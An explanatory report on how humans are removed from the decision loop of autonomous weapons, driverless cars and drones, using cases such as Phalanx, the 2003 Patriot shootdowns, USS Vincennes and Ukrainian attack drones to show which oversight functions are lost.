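# Weapons, vehicles and robots that act without a human in the loop: why the human is removed and what oversight is lost

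## What it means to take the human out of the loop

Some machines that can kill or injure people now act without a person approving or watching each decision. They include defences that shoot down incoming missiles, attack drones that pick their own targets, driverless taxis, and some robots in warehouses, homes and operating rooms. Engineers and soldiers describe such machines by where the human stands in relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a machine senses its surroundings, selects an action, carries it out and starts again. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) finds the term in a 1965 review of artificial intelligence that M. J. Pedelty wrote for NASA. Pedelty divided control systems into two categories, those with a human in the loop and those without, but current usage has three.

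A human is *in the loop* when a machine cannot act until a person approves the particular action. For example, a navigation app may propose a detour and wait for the driver to accept it. A homing missile also has a human in the loop when a pilot chooses the target aircraft and launches the missile, even though electronics then steer it.

A human is *on the loop* when a machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it in time. An everyday example is adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep a gap behind the car ahead. A military example is an air-defence battery in automatic mode, provided the approaching aircraft is slow enough for the crew to stop the battery from firing.

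A human is *out of the loop* when a machine, once switched on, chooses and acts without anyone able to approve or stop the particular action in time. An airbag inflates before the driver could consent. A land mine can sit for months and then explode under whoever steps on it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the category also includes weapons that meet the Pentagon's definition of autonomous, which means that once activated they can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

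### A sentry gun with an off switch

Many published definitions leave out the words "in time", but the SGR-A1, a sentry gun that Samsung Techwin built for South Korea's border with the North, shows why they matter. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) describes cameras and heat and motion detectors that can spot a person two miles away by day and one mile at night. The gun can call out a warning, recognise raised hands as surrender, and fire a light machine gun at up to 800 metres. Whether it can fire without permission is disputed. Several journalists and academics reported that it had an automatic mode, which Samsung denied.

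Even if the reports were right, an operator could still disable the gun, either remotely or by hand at the gun, and for that reason Velez-Green places the human on the loop. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on autonomous weapons, considers a similar gun with a similar switch and places the human out of the loop, on the ground that the gun selects and engages its targets and that a person's ability to monitor and react "pales in comparison to the machine". The entry also calls the difference between the two positions one of degree.

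Both classifications can be correct, depending on the circumstances. If the gun detects a figure, calls a warning and then waits ten seconds, an operator with one screen has ten seconds to see that the figure is a deserter with empty hands and to press the switch. That operator is on the loop. Without the pause, the gun fires its first burst before the operator has made sense of the picture. Velez-Green concedes that the switch would prevent a massacre but might not save the first people hit. The human is therefore out of the loop for the first burst and on it for a burst half a minute later. Even with the pause, if the same operator has twenty guns and an attack comes at several places at once, most of the guns will fire unwatched.

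The hardware stayed the same in all of these variations; only the settings and staffing changed, and a buyer may control both. StrategyPage (2020) reports that the maker of another South Korean sentry gun, the Super aEgis II, will modify most of its safety features at a customer's request, so that software can detect people and open fire. It is unclear whether that gun has ever hit anyone in automatic mode.

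Missile defences raise the same difficulty. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) classifies them as human on the loop because a crew watches and can shut the system down, but adds that the crew may be unable to intervene before a wrong engagement happens. Under the definitions used here, a crew that cannot intervene in time is out of the loop for the first wrong engagement and on the loop only for later ones.

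DiNapoli would rather drop the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" altogether. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead. The United States Air Force is developing uncrewed jets that will fly alongside a crewed fighter whose pilot "calls plays", and it is unclear whether calling plays counts as being in the loop. DiNapoli also objects that the terms include no standard for how good the human's involvement has to be, and that they obscure the role of the people who design and test the system long before anyone switches it on.

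These are good reasons to name the action and the time available whenever the terms are used, but weaker reasons to abandon the terms. DiNapoli prefers to replace them with "meaningful human control", which requires people to understand and direct a weapon well enough to be responsible for each attack. But Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) report in *Meaningful Human Command* that experts have yet to agree on what such control requires.

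### Autonomy belongs to a function

Scharre and Horowitz consider the word "autonomous" meaningless until somebody names the task. A toaster and a mine are both simple mechanical devices that work without supervision once activated, but people campaign only against the mine. A driverless car steers and brakes by itself, but its passenger still chooses where to go.

Using a weapon involves a chain of tasks: finding possible targets, tracking them, identifying them, deciding which to attack and in what order, aiming, timing the shot, homing in, and detonating. Armed forces automated some of these long ago. The German Wren torpedo of the Second World War ran straight for 400 metres, then used two underwater microphones to steer towards the noise of a ship's propeller. A submariner had already chosen the ship. Israel's Harpy, an uncrewed aircraft that destroys itself on impact, flies a search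 pattern over a wide area and dives onto an enemy radar when it detects one. Its operators know what class of target it will attack, but not which one. Both weapons home in automatically, but the Harpy also selects the target.

How sophisticated a machine is also doesn't determine whether a human supervises it. A mine has almost no equipment for telling one thing from another and operates unsupervised, while a modern fighter has a great deal of such equipment and its pilot still decides which aircraft to shoot at.

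The car industry has a scale built on the same idea. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an engineers' association, sorts driving automation into six levels:

- Level 0: a person does all the driving.
- Level 1: a feature handles either steering or speed, and the driver supervises.
- Level 2: features handle both, and the driver still supervises.
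- Level 3: the system does all the driving under set conditions, and a person stays ready to take over when alerted.
- Level 4: the system does all the driving under set conditions and can bring the car to a safe stop without anyone's help.
- Level 5: the same, without the set conditions.

A level of driving automation describes the feature engaged at the moment, so one car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in a side street. It also describes the role the designers assigned to the person, not what the person is actually doing. A driver who stops watching the road under Level 1 cruise control still has the role of driver "even while s/he is neglecting it", so the level is poor evidence that anybody is paying attention.

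### Four reasons for removing the person

Militaries and companies usually take people out of the loop because there is too little time for a person to act, no communications link, too many machines for each person to supervise, or too much cost or danger in keeping a person involved.

Speed is the reason defence planners mention most readily for removing the human. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI's survey *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) lists it as one of the most important advantages of autonomy, above all against fast projectiles, in air combat and in cyber-defence. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) gives a rule of thumb based on timing for the United States Air Force's research laboratory. It recommends human approval for separate decisions with long gaps between them, such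 as planning a flight path, and human supervision where a person's decision may come too slowly.

Hobbs and Li give a different reason for operating with no human involvement, which is the lack of regular communication. An enemy can jam a radio link, and deep water blocks one. SIPRI adds the Arctic and potentially outer space to the places where communication is a problem. A machine that must wait for permission cannot act when the link is down, even if it has an hour to do so.

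The number of machines and targets matters because a person can attend to only so many at once. Velez-Green argues that waves of attackers, or intrusions at several points at once, would overwhelm operators who had to approve every shot from every gun. The same limit applies to swarms of drones, and a taxi company with a thousand driverless cars would gain little from automation if it employed a thousand people to watch them.

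That last example is partly about cost. SIPRI cites a study in which keeping one drone on continuous surveillance required a rotating crew of 10 pilots, 10 sensor operators and 10 mission controllers, plus 80 people to manage and process the data. A US Air Force study found that having one pilot control several drones could cut personnel by half or more. Pilots of combat aircraft also need to fly 10 to 20 hours every month to keep their skills, whereas an autonomous aircraft can stay in storage. These arguments usually combine cost with danger, under the military heading of "dull, dirty or dangerous" work.

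The four reasons for removing the human justify different amounts of autonomy. A lack of time justifies it only for the moments when a person would be too slow, and a broken link only until the link is restored. An organisation could fix a shortage of operators by hiring, so automating for this reason is often a decision about money. Danger alone only justifies moving the person somewhere safe, which a remotely piloted drone already does. SIPRI also lists accuracy as a benefit, but the Wren torpedo got its accuracy from automatic homing while a human still chose the ship.

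Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions. Its paper *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that autonomy is most useful in the conditions where current AI is most fragile and a human fail-safe is hardest to keep. The point about the fail-safe is close to true by definition, because the case for removing a person would be much weaker if that person could reach the machine in time.

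### What the person was there to do

Paul Scharre divides the human's work in using a weapon into three roles: essential operator, moral agent and fail-safe (cited in Crootof, Kaminski and Price, *Humans in the Loop*, 2023). Automation is meant to replace the operator. People mean the other two roles when they speak of oversight, and these consist of five functions: judging context, noticing malfunction, stopping the action, keeping an independent record, and answering for the result.

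*Judging context* means recognising situations the rules do not cover. Samsung's engineers made this judgement in advance when they programmed the SGR-A1 to treat anyone in the demilitarised zone as an enemy. Velez-Green defends the choice on the grounds that civilians cannot enter the zone and most North Korean refugees flee through China. But some refugees do not take that route, and a person watching the screen is the most likely to tell one of them from a raider.

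*Noticing malfunction* depends on what the machine displays. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the instruments showed a valve as closed when it was open, and no instrument measured whether water covered the reactor core. Crootof, Kaminski and Price recount that the staff responded by taking steps that uncovered the core. Fighter pilots face a milder version of this problem in combat beyond visual range, where they approve a shot at an aircraft they know only from a computer's report.

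*Stopping the action* needs a working control and enough time to use it, as the sentry gun showed.

An *independent record* is an account of events that does not come from the machine or its maker. People don't reliably provide one either. *Warfare* cites research suggesting that up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Loyalty to comrades doesn't affect a machine's log, but the company or army that owns the log may have something to hide.

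*Answering for the result* means that a court, an inquiry or a victim's family can question someone who had enough control to be held responsible. Without that control, the human becomes a scapegoat. After two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Boeing at first blamed the pilots. Investigators later found that the automated flight-control system had a design flaw and that Boeing had misled the regulator about it, which left the pilots' training materials without adequate information. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues more generally that arrangements with a human in the loop often fail for reasons outside that human's control, and that British and European law does not yet properly allow for this.

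So a person's presence doesn't guarantee any of the five functions. Crootof, Kaminski and Price conclude that humans in the loop are often ineffective, partly because they rubber-stamp decisions, lose skills they no longer practise, and fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Removing such a person may lose little, but if the person did the job well, the machine's designers have to replace what is lost or do without it. Each case that follows can be described by which of the four reasons led to the human's removal and which of the five functions were lost as a result.

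### The time budget of a car

The argument from time is the easiest to check because it only requires arithmetic. The *time budget* is the time between the moment a danger can be detected and the last moment when acting still helps. For a car, "helps" means that the car stops before it hits anyone.

Take a car travelling at 13.4 metres per second, which is 30 miles per hour. A pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead. The brakes can slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, a reasonable figure for hard braking on a dry road. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration:

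13.4² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 12.8 m

That leaves 12.2 metres before braking must begin. At 13.4 metres per second, the car covers that distance in about 0.9 seconds, which is all the time available to see the pedestrian, understand what is happening and apply the brakes.

The reaction times below are assumptions, chosen to be plausible for an ordinary driver and an automatic system. The remote operator has the driver's reaction time plus 0.2 seconds of radio delay.

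| Who brakes | Delay before braking | Distance covered by then | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 0.3 s | 4.0 m | Stops about 8 m short |
| Driver in the car | 1.5 s | 20.1 m | Hits at about 10.5 m/s |
| Remote operator | 1.7 s | 22.8 m | Hits at about 12.2 m/s |

Even an attentive driver with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds hits the pedestrian at 10.5 metres per second, nearly four-fifths of the original speed, because the car covers most of the distance before the brakes come on.

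A remote operator in a control room could not stop the car in time either, because sending the picture to the operator and the command back to the car adds a delay to the human reaction time. With a 0.2-second delay, the operator would have to react in 0.7 seconds to stop short of the pedestrian. With a 0.4-second delay, the car would reach the pedestrian before braking had even started. A better network would not solve the problem, since even with no delay the remote operator would only match the driver who hit the pedestrian at 10.5 metres per second.

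Remote staff can do well at decisions that aren't urgent. SAE International's driving automation standard, *J3016* (2021), distinguishes remote driving, in which a distant person steers and brakes in real time, from remote assistance, in which that person informs or advises a vehicle that continues to drive itself. In one of its examples, a driverless car stops because an object in its lane seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and clears the car to proceed. The assistant can take half a minute to decide because the car has already stopped.

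The argument from time shows that a machine should be allowed to brake, but not that the hours before and after should go unsupervised. The 0.9 seconds depend on the car's speed and the sight distance, and somebody chose the speed. With the pedestrian at the same 25 metres, a driver with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds would stop in time from any speed below about 11 metres per second, or 24 miles per hour. Whoever decides how fast a car may pass a row of parked vans has days to make that decision.

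Engineers have long been able to automate a brief emergency action without automating the rest of the job. SAE International excludes automatic emergency braking from its levels of driving automation because the system intervenes only for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged. A car with emergency braking and no other automation is still at Level 0. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System similarly leaves the flying to the pilot until the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. Hobbs and Li explain that it acts only after a human pilot would have acted, and that its designers ranked "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. The system entered service in autumn 2014, and by 2023 it had saved 13 pilots in 12 aircraft.

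A driverless car does not necessarily need someone in the seat, since people who only monitor a machine tend to become less attentive. But someone still has to decide which streets the car may use, find out if a brake has started pulling to the left, and take the car out of service if it has. A person has far longer than 0.9 seconds for any of these tasks.

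## Automatic missile defence: Phalanx and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Missile defence is the strongest case for removing the human on grounds of speed. Suppose a missile flies towards a ship at 680 metres per second, about twice the speed of sound, and the ship's radar first detects it 25 kilometres away. The time until impact is:

25,000 ÷ 680 ≈ 37 s

If the missile is still flying at 2 kilometres, the time left is:

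2,000 ÷ 680 ≈ 3 s

A more powerful radar would not help much, because many anti-ship missiles fly a few metres above the waves, where the curve of the Earth hides them. A radar 15 metres above the sea cannot detect a missile at a height of 5 metres until it is about 25 kilometres away.

The crew cannot use all 37 seconds, because a defending missile needs time to reach the attacking one. If the defending missile flies at 1,000 metres per second and has to hit its target at least 5 kilometres from the ship, it must launch within about 24 seconds of the first detection. In that time the radar has to establish a track, and a person or a computer has to classify it and decide to fire. A trained sailor might manage this once, but nobody could with 3 seconds left, since the driver in the braking example needed half that time just to press a pedal.

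### The gun for the last two kilometres

Phalanx is a six-barrelled 20 mm cannon with its own radars, built to shoot down missiles that have got past a ship's other defences. American warships have carried it since 1980. According to the U.S. Navy's fact file *MK 15*, Phalanx can search, detect, evaluate, track, fire and assess the result by itself.

A search radar measures the distance, direction, speed and height of objects in the air. The computer then applies a few tests, none of which concerns who owns the object. It discards anything moving away from the ship. It checks whether the object is on course to hit the ship or could still turn to do so, and whether its speed is within a range the crew can adjust. If the object passes, the gun swings round, and a narrower, more precise radar takes over at about 8 kilometres. The gun opens fire at about 2 kilometres, shooting 75 rounds a second.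 The radar tracks both the bullets and the target, so the computer can correct the aim during the burst.

When several missiles arrive together, the ship also needs to rank them. *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a training text on naval radars, describes the Ship Self-Defense System, software on some American ships that merges tracks from several sensors, ranks the threats by priority and helps assign a gun, missile or decoy to each.

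Phalanx has two main modes. In manual mode, the computer identifies a threat and displays "recommend fire", and an operator fires the gun, which keeps a human in the loop. In automatic mode, the gun fires by itself. The operator can use an override to break off, but with 3 seconds to impact, the operator is out of the loop. The crew makes its real decisions earlier, when it chooses the mode and the speed limits and checks whether friendly aircraft are near.

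Crews have come to harm both when Phalanx was inactive and when it was active. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. The crew expected no attack and had left Phalanx in standby, and 37 sailors died. In a 1989 exercise, a Phalanx shot down a target drone, fired again at the falling wreck and killed an officer on another ship. In February 1991 the frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx in automatic mode when the battleship USS Missouri, a few kilometres away, released a cloud of chaff (material that confuses radar) to decoy an Iraqi missile. The Jarrett's gun fired at the chaff and four rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody was hurt.

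The gun has also worked as intended. In January 2024, the Phalanx on the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a missile fired by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, after the missile came within a mile of the ship. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers a mile in about five seconds.

### How a Patriot battery decides

Patriot is the US Army's land-based defence against aircraft and missiles. A battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where the crew sits. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's decision cycle, drawing on Hawley's more than 35 years of work on air defence as an engineering psychologist.

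The Patriot's radar detects an object, and the computer uses its flight path and other characteristics to classify it as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or some other type. The computer then ranks the threats by urgency. The crew is supposed to add information the radar cannot supply, such as knowledge of friendly flights, and to apply the rules of engagement. In semi-automatic mode the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In either mode an operator can abort the missile in flight.

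An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a short-lived American defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard's computer was designed to direct the interception of the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where there would be little else to hit. Patriot operates in lower airspace, which friendly aircraft also use. Hawley's early studies suggested that Patriot's software handled ambiguous cases too badly for automatic use against aircraft, and the Army originally told crews not to use the automatic mode.

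The Gulf War of 1991 changed the Army's attitude. Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles came too fast for the semi-automatic mode, so crews switched to automatic. Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft, but none were shot down, and the Army came home confident. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning of the risks, but it didn't persuade the people developing the system and its training. After the war, the Army used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

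Patriot had also failed in the opposite way during that war. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, describes a Scud strike on a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, that killed 28 American soldiers. A software timing error had grown the longer the system ran, until the battery could no longer track incoming missiles precisely. Specialists knew of the fault and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

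### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the British board of inquiry's findings. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles as the Tornado began its descent at about 18,000 feet. The Tornado's flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions. A symbol on the crew's display showed such a missile coming straight at them.

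The battery then queried the aircraft using *identification friend or foe* (IFF), in which a friendly aircraft's equipment automatically replies to a coded radio signal. It received no reply, but this was weak evidence that the target was hostile, because neither an enemy missile nor a friendly aircraft with broken equipment would reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

The hit instantly killed both men aboard, the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Barry Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Rhys Williams (Ministry of Defence, *Flight Lieutenant Kevin Barry Main and Flight Lieutenant David Rhys Williams*, 2003).

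The board found faults with both the aircraft and the battery. The Tornado did not answer the encrypted query, called Mode 4, most likely because of a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler unencrypted code, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded its codes into the battery's equipment. A power failure might also have stopped the Tornado from replying in Mode 1, but the board still thought the missing codes made the accident more likely.

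Programmers had based the criteria on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The crew's communications equipment was also still in transit from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The board thought this picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

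The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a real missile. US Central Command's investigation concluded that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

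According to the British account, people decided to launch. They had very little to check that decision against, because the display, the failed query and their training all favoured firing. Hawley calls an automated system with an inadequately trained crew "a de facto fully automated system".

### The order to get ready

Two days later a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and hit it with a missile, but nobody was hurt.

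Commanders had meanwhile tried to restore a human check. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could be fired until someone switched a launcher back to ready. Hawley describes this as a "second look" before firing.

On 2 April the arrangement failed after radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. Ding explains that Patriot radars could create such "ghost tracks" when they worked close together and followed the same aircraft. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, wanting only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which the director had either forgotten or never known, and a launcher fired as soon as it became ready.

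The interceptor was a PAC-3, a type that switches on its own seeker as it nears its target and destroys the target by colliding with it. It found no ballistic missile and instead hit a US Navy F/A-18C. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk and died instantly, as The Register (2004) reported. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had hit an aircraft.

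An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, since the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do. The case also shows the risk of improvised safeguards, because standby gave people control over whether the battery could fire but turned an ordinary instruction to prepare into an order to shoot.

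### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's performance against missiles a substantial success. Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of the engagements were successes and one was a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Anyone who argues for restricting Patriot has to consider the people those interceptions may have saved.

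Hawley counts 11 engagements in all, two of them against friendly aircraft, so nearly one in five was a mistake. The error rate seems low when measured against all coalition flights. The board counted about 41,000 flights during the 30 days of fighting, or one shootdown for about every 20,500.

Both figures are correct, because friendly aircraft far outnumbered hostile missiles. Suppose a system detects all nine hostile missiles and misclassifies only one friendly flight in 10,000. Over the same month it would raise nine true alarms and about four false ones, so a crew that trusted every alarm would be wrong almost a third of the time. Testers therefore cannot tell much from a low error rate about how often a crew should believe an alarm, unless they also know how many friendly aircraft will be flying.

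The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic, which would make sense under heavy missile attack but did not suit the 2003 war. The designers' priority was to stop missiles, and the safety of friendly aircrews depended heavily on an IFF system that had already performed badly in many exercises. The board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

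### What changed afterwards

After White's death the US Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, withdrew their authority to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that there is often too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile arrives, and that the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came, so the rule was never tested. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

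The Army also added oversight to the decisions before firing, and trainees now learn to question the computer's classification. The British set out to fit a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and to confirm after take-off that each aircraft's IFF was working. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over the battery, supported by new software, displays and training.

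Hawley and Ding give reasons to doubt that more operator control would be enough. Staying alert at the console is hard, and a general described the work as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom and one minute of panic. Training has not grown much longer, and tests of new software still produce incidents like those of 2003 when events differ from the planned scenario. Ding doubts that even experienced operators could have done much, because they had so little time and information to overrule the computer. Ding puts more of the blame on a development process that consulted soldiers too late.

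Ding's argument fits the Tornado shootdown well. People could have made most of the useful corrections before the aircraft took off, when they had hours or weeks to narrow the missile criteria, load the Mode 1 codes and plan a route around the batteries.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes, which was in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz, fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger airliner they mistook for an Iranian F-14 fighter. All 290 people aboard the airliner died.

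The Vincennes had Aegis, a combat system that automates much of the work of tracking targets and matching weapons to them. The official investigation found that Aegis had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, but the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship. About four minutes passed between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire, far longer than Phalanx allows and four times what the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had.

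Investigators blamed the mistake mainly on stress and expectation, since a crew that expects an attack may misread evidence to fit one. Ding gives more weight to the display, which had no indicator of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Operators had to compare altitude readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer with combat experience who worked on Aegis in the 1970s, had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator.

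The crew may also have been reading data from a different aircraft. In one reconstruction, Aegis automatically replaced the airliner's track number, 4474, with one that a nearby American ship had entered. The old number was then assigned to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. When the Vincennes's crew asked about 4474, they would have got readings for that aircraft, which really was descending. Alternatively, somebody may have misread the airliner's decreasing distance as decreasing altitude. Ding treats neither explanation as settled. An alert about the changed track number could have prevented the first error, and a rate-of-change indicator could have prevented the second.

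In 2003 Patriot operators believed a system that was wrong, whereas the crew that shot down Flight 655 in 1988 misread accurate data from Aegis. Accurate altitude data is not enough to identify an airliner, so this difference does not show that Aegis should have made the decision. Whether an automatic Aegis would have fired depends on the rules that programmers had given it. A rule that excluded climbing aircraft would have spared Flight 655, but under a rule that covered any unidentified aircraft approaching a warship in battle, Aegis might have shot it down.

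The cases also don't show whether people or machines make fewer mistakes. They are famous because they went wrong, and nobody has published a count of how often a crew or a computer correctly held fire. The death tolls don't settle the question either, because they depended mostly on the type of aircraft hit.

The comparison shows that a human check adds protection only when the person has information the machine lacks, or can use the machine's information better than its software does. The Patriot crew had no wider picture of the airspace, so their approval mostly repeated the computer's answer. The Vincennes's crew had the aircraft's correct altitude available but could not easily see how it was changing. A second person at the same screen would have done little for either crew.

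### The Gettysburg and the drones

The same weaknesses reappeared in the Red Sea. Early on 22 December 2024, after hours of Houthi attacks, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to their carrier. The first destroyed a jet whose crew had just ejected. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target.

According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, the ship's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed and had tagged the two jets as "unknown". They also wrongly believed that their IFF and data link were working. Someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but the officer on watch did not give an order to stop until almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

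The captain had decided to fire, and the investigation held the captain responsible. But according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, a Navy official said the IFF fault existed "across the board", not only on the Gettysburg. The ship had also spent only 7 of the 45 days before the shootdown operating with the carrier group whose aircraft it was meant to recognise. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis and started 15 training initiatives.

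Friendly aircraft remain at risk. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, early in the war with Iran. The shootdowns alone do not show whether a person or a computer chose the targets.

Drones pose a different problem from fast missiles because they are slow but numerous. A propeller-driven attack drone flying at 50 metres per second needs more than eight minutes to cover 25 kilometres, so an operator can examine a single drone with care. If fifty arrive together, the operator has 10 seconds for each, assuming no other tasks. The reason for automating is then the number of targets, and more operators or earlier warning would help, as they could not against a fast missile 2 kilometres away.

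The current Phalanx has a camera-like sensor for drones and small boats, so an operator can identify a target by sight. The gun holds 1,550 rounds, which last about 31 seconds at the rate it fires against these targets, so the crew must also avoid wasting them. Hawley criticises Patriot but accepts that a mass attack can require near-autonomous operation, and warns that operators who insist on controlling too much may be overwhelmed.

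### Why these weapons are the least disputed

Governments and campaigners object far less to Phalanx than to weapons that search for people, and Pentagon policy exempts such supervised defensive weapons from a special senior review. This is largely because of what Phalanx targets. An incoming missile has nobody aboard, and very little else approaches a ship at twice the speed of sound, so a few measurements can distinguish it from most harmless objects. A mistaken burst may still hit someone, but the software does not have to tell soldiers from civilians.

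The weapon's location also matters. A ship or a base has a crew who know which friendly aircraft are due, can keep them away from the guns, and could die if they switch the defence off at the wrong time. The crew can also restrict automatic fire to the minutes when they expect an attack, so their knowledge of what is nearby is still accurate when the gun fires. That would not be true of a weapon left to search a wide area for days.

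In 2003, Patriot lacked much of this protection. Its missile criteria were broad enough to include a descending jet, its radars covered airspace full of coalition aircraft, and its batteries stayed on guard for weeks. Phalanx can lose the same protection because its targets include fast, low-flying aircraft as well as missiles. If a damaged jet approaches its own carrier low and fast, without warning, the pilot's safety may depend on whether someone has already taken the gun out of automatic mode.

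## Drones that chose their own targets in the war in Ukraine

Phalanx fires by itself because its crew has only seconds to react to a missile. The small attack drones used in the war in Ukraine fly at about the speed of a car, so a person would usually have time to look at each target before the drone struck it, but getting the picture to that person is difficult. Most of these are *FPV* (first-person view) drones. The pilot wears goggles that show the view from the drone's camera and steers the drone into the target, where it explodes. The pilot stays in the loop until the drone hits, provided the radio link holds.

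### Locking on and choosing

With *lock-on*, the pilot marks an object in the camera's picture, such as a truck, and software follows it and steers the drone into it even if the pilot's link to the drone fails. With *target selection*, people give the drone a place to go and a list of types of object to attack. Software compares the camera's picture with the list, and the drone dives at a match. Nobody has chosen that particular object, and perhaps nobody on the attacking side knew it was there. Lock-on resembles the Wren torpedo, which was fired after a crew had chosen a ship, while target selection resembles the radar-hunting Harpy.

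Target selection also makes the last human decision much older by the time the explosive goes off. Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres per second. If it locks on 400 metres from a truck and then loses the link, it hits the truck 20 seconds after the pilot chose it. If it instead flies 5 kilometres to a search area and finds a truck after ten minutes of searching, the last human decision is about 14 minutes old:

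5,000 ÷ 20 + 600 = 850 s

Not much changes around a truck in 20 seconds. In 14 minutes its crew can surrender, or an ambulance can pull up beside it.

Lock-on was the only form of machine vision in wide use in the war until August 2026, according to *NYT* (2026), the exiled Russian news outlet Meduza's summary of a New York Times investigation. An earlier report from the Washington think tank CSIS, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, similarly describes fully autonomous warfare as an aspiration and human oversight as critical when deciding to attack. Some cases fall between lock-on and full autonomy. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* relays a Wall Street Journal account of a night mission in which three Ukrainian drones flew towards a Russian position that people had apparently chosen, and the drones'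 software determined when to strike.

The same camera and computer can do either job, so an army can move from lock-on to target selection by changing the software. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) argues that military rules and purchasing are badly prepared for this, because they are based on the assumption that equipment keeps the abilities it had when it was bought. Because the hardware is the same, an outsider also can't tell from a drone's shape, or even its parts, which job it does.

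### What jamming explains

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies a drone uses, so that the drone's receiver cannot pick out the pilot's commands. Distance favours the jammer, because a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance and an attacking drone flies away from its pilot and towards the enemy. If the pilot is 5 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 500 metres from it, the jammer's signal is stronger at the drone by a factor of:

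(5,000 ÷ 500)² = 100

Lock-on lets a drone finish its attack if the link fails after the pilot has found a target, but it does not help if the link fails 3 kilometres out, before the camera shows anything to mark. Jamming that early creates a demand for drones that select their own targets, and the need for speed plays little part in it.

Drones had been gaining autonomy for some time. *NYT* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting by the Belarusian news site Charter 97, describes Ukrainian units adopting autonomous and semi-autonomous drones that resist jamming. craigssmith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* reports that the systems it had examined by March 2026 could navigate by themselves, keep going under jamming and complete a strike, but a person still had to choose the target.

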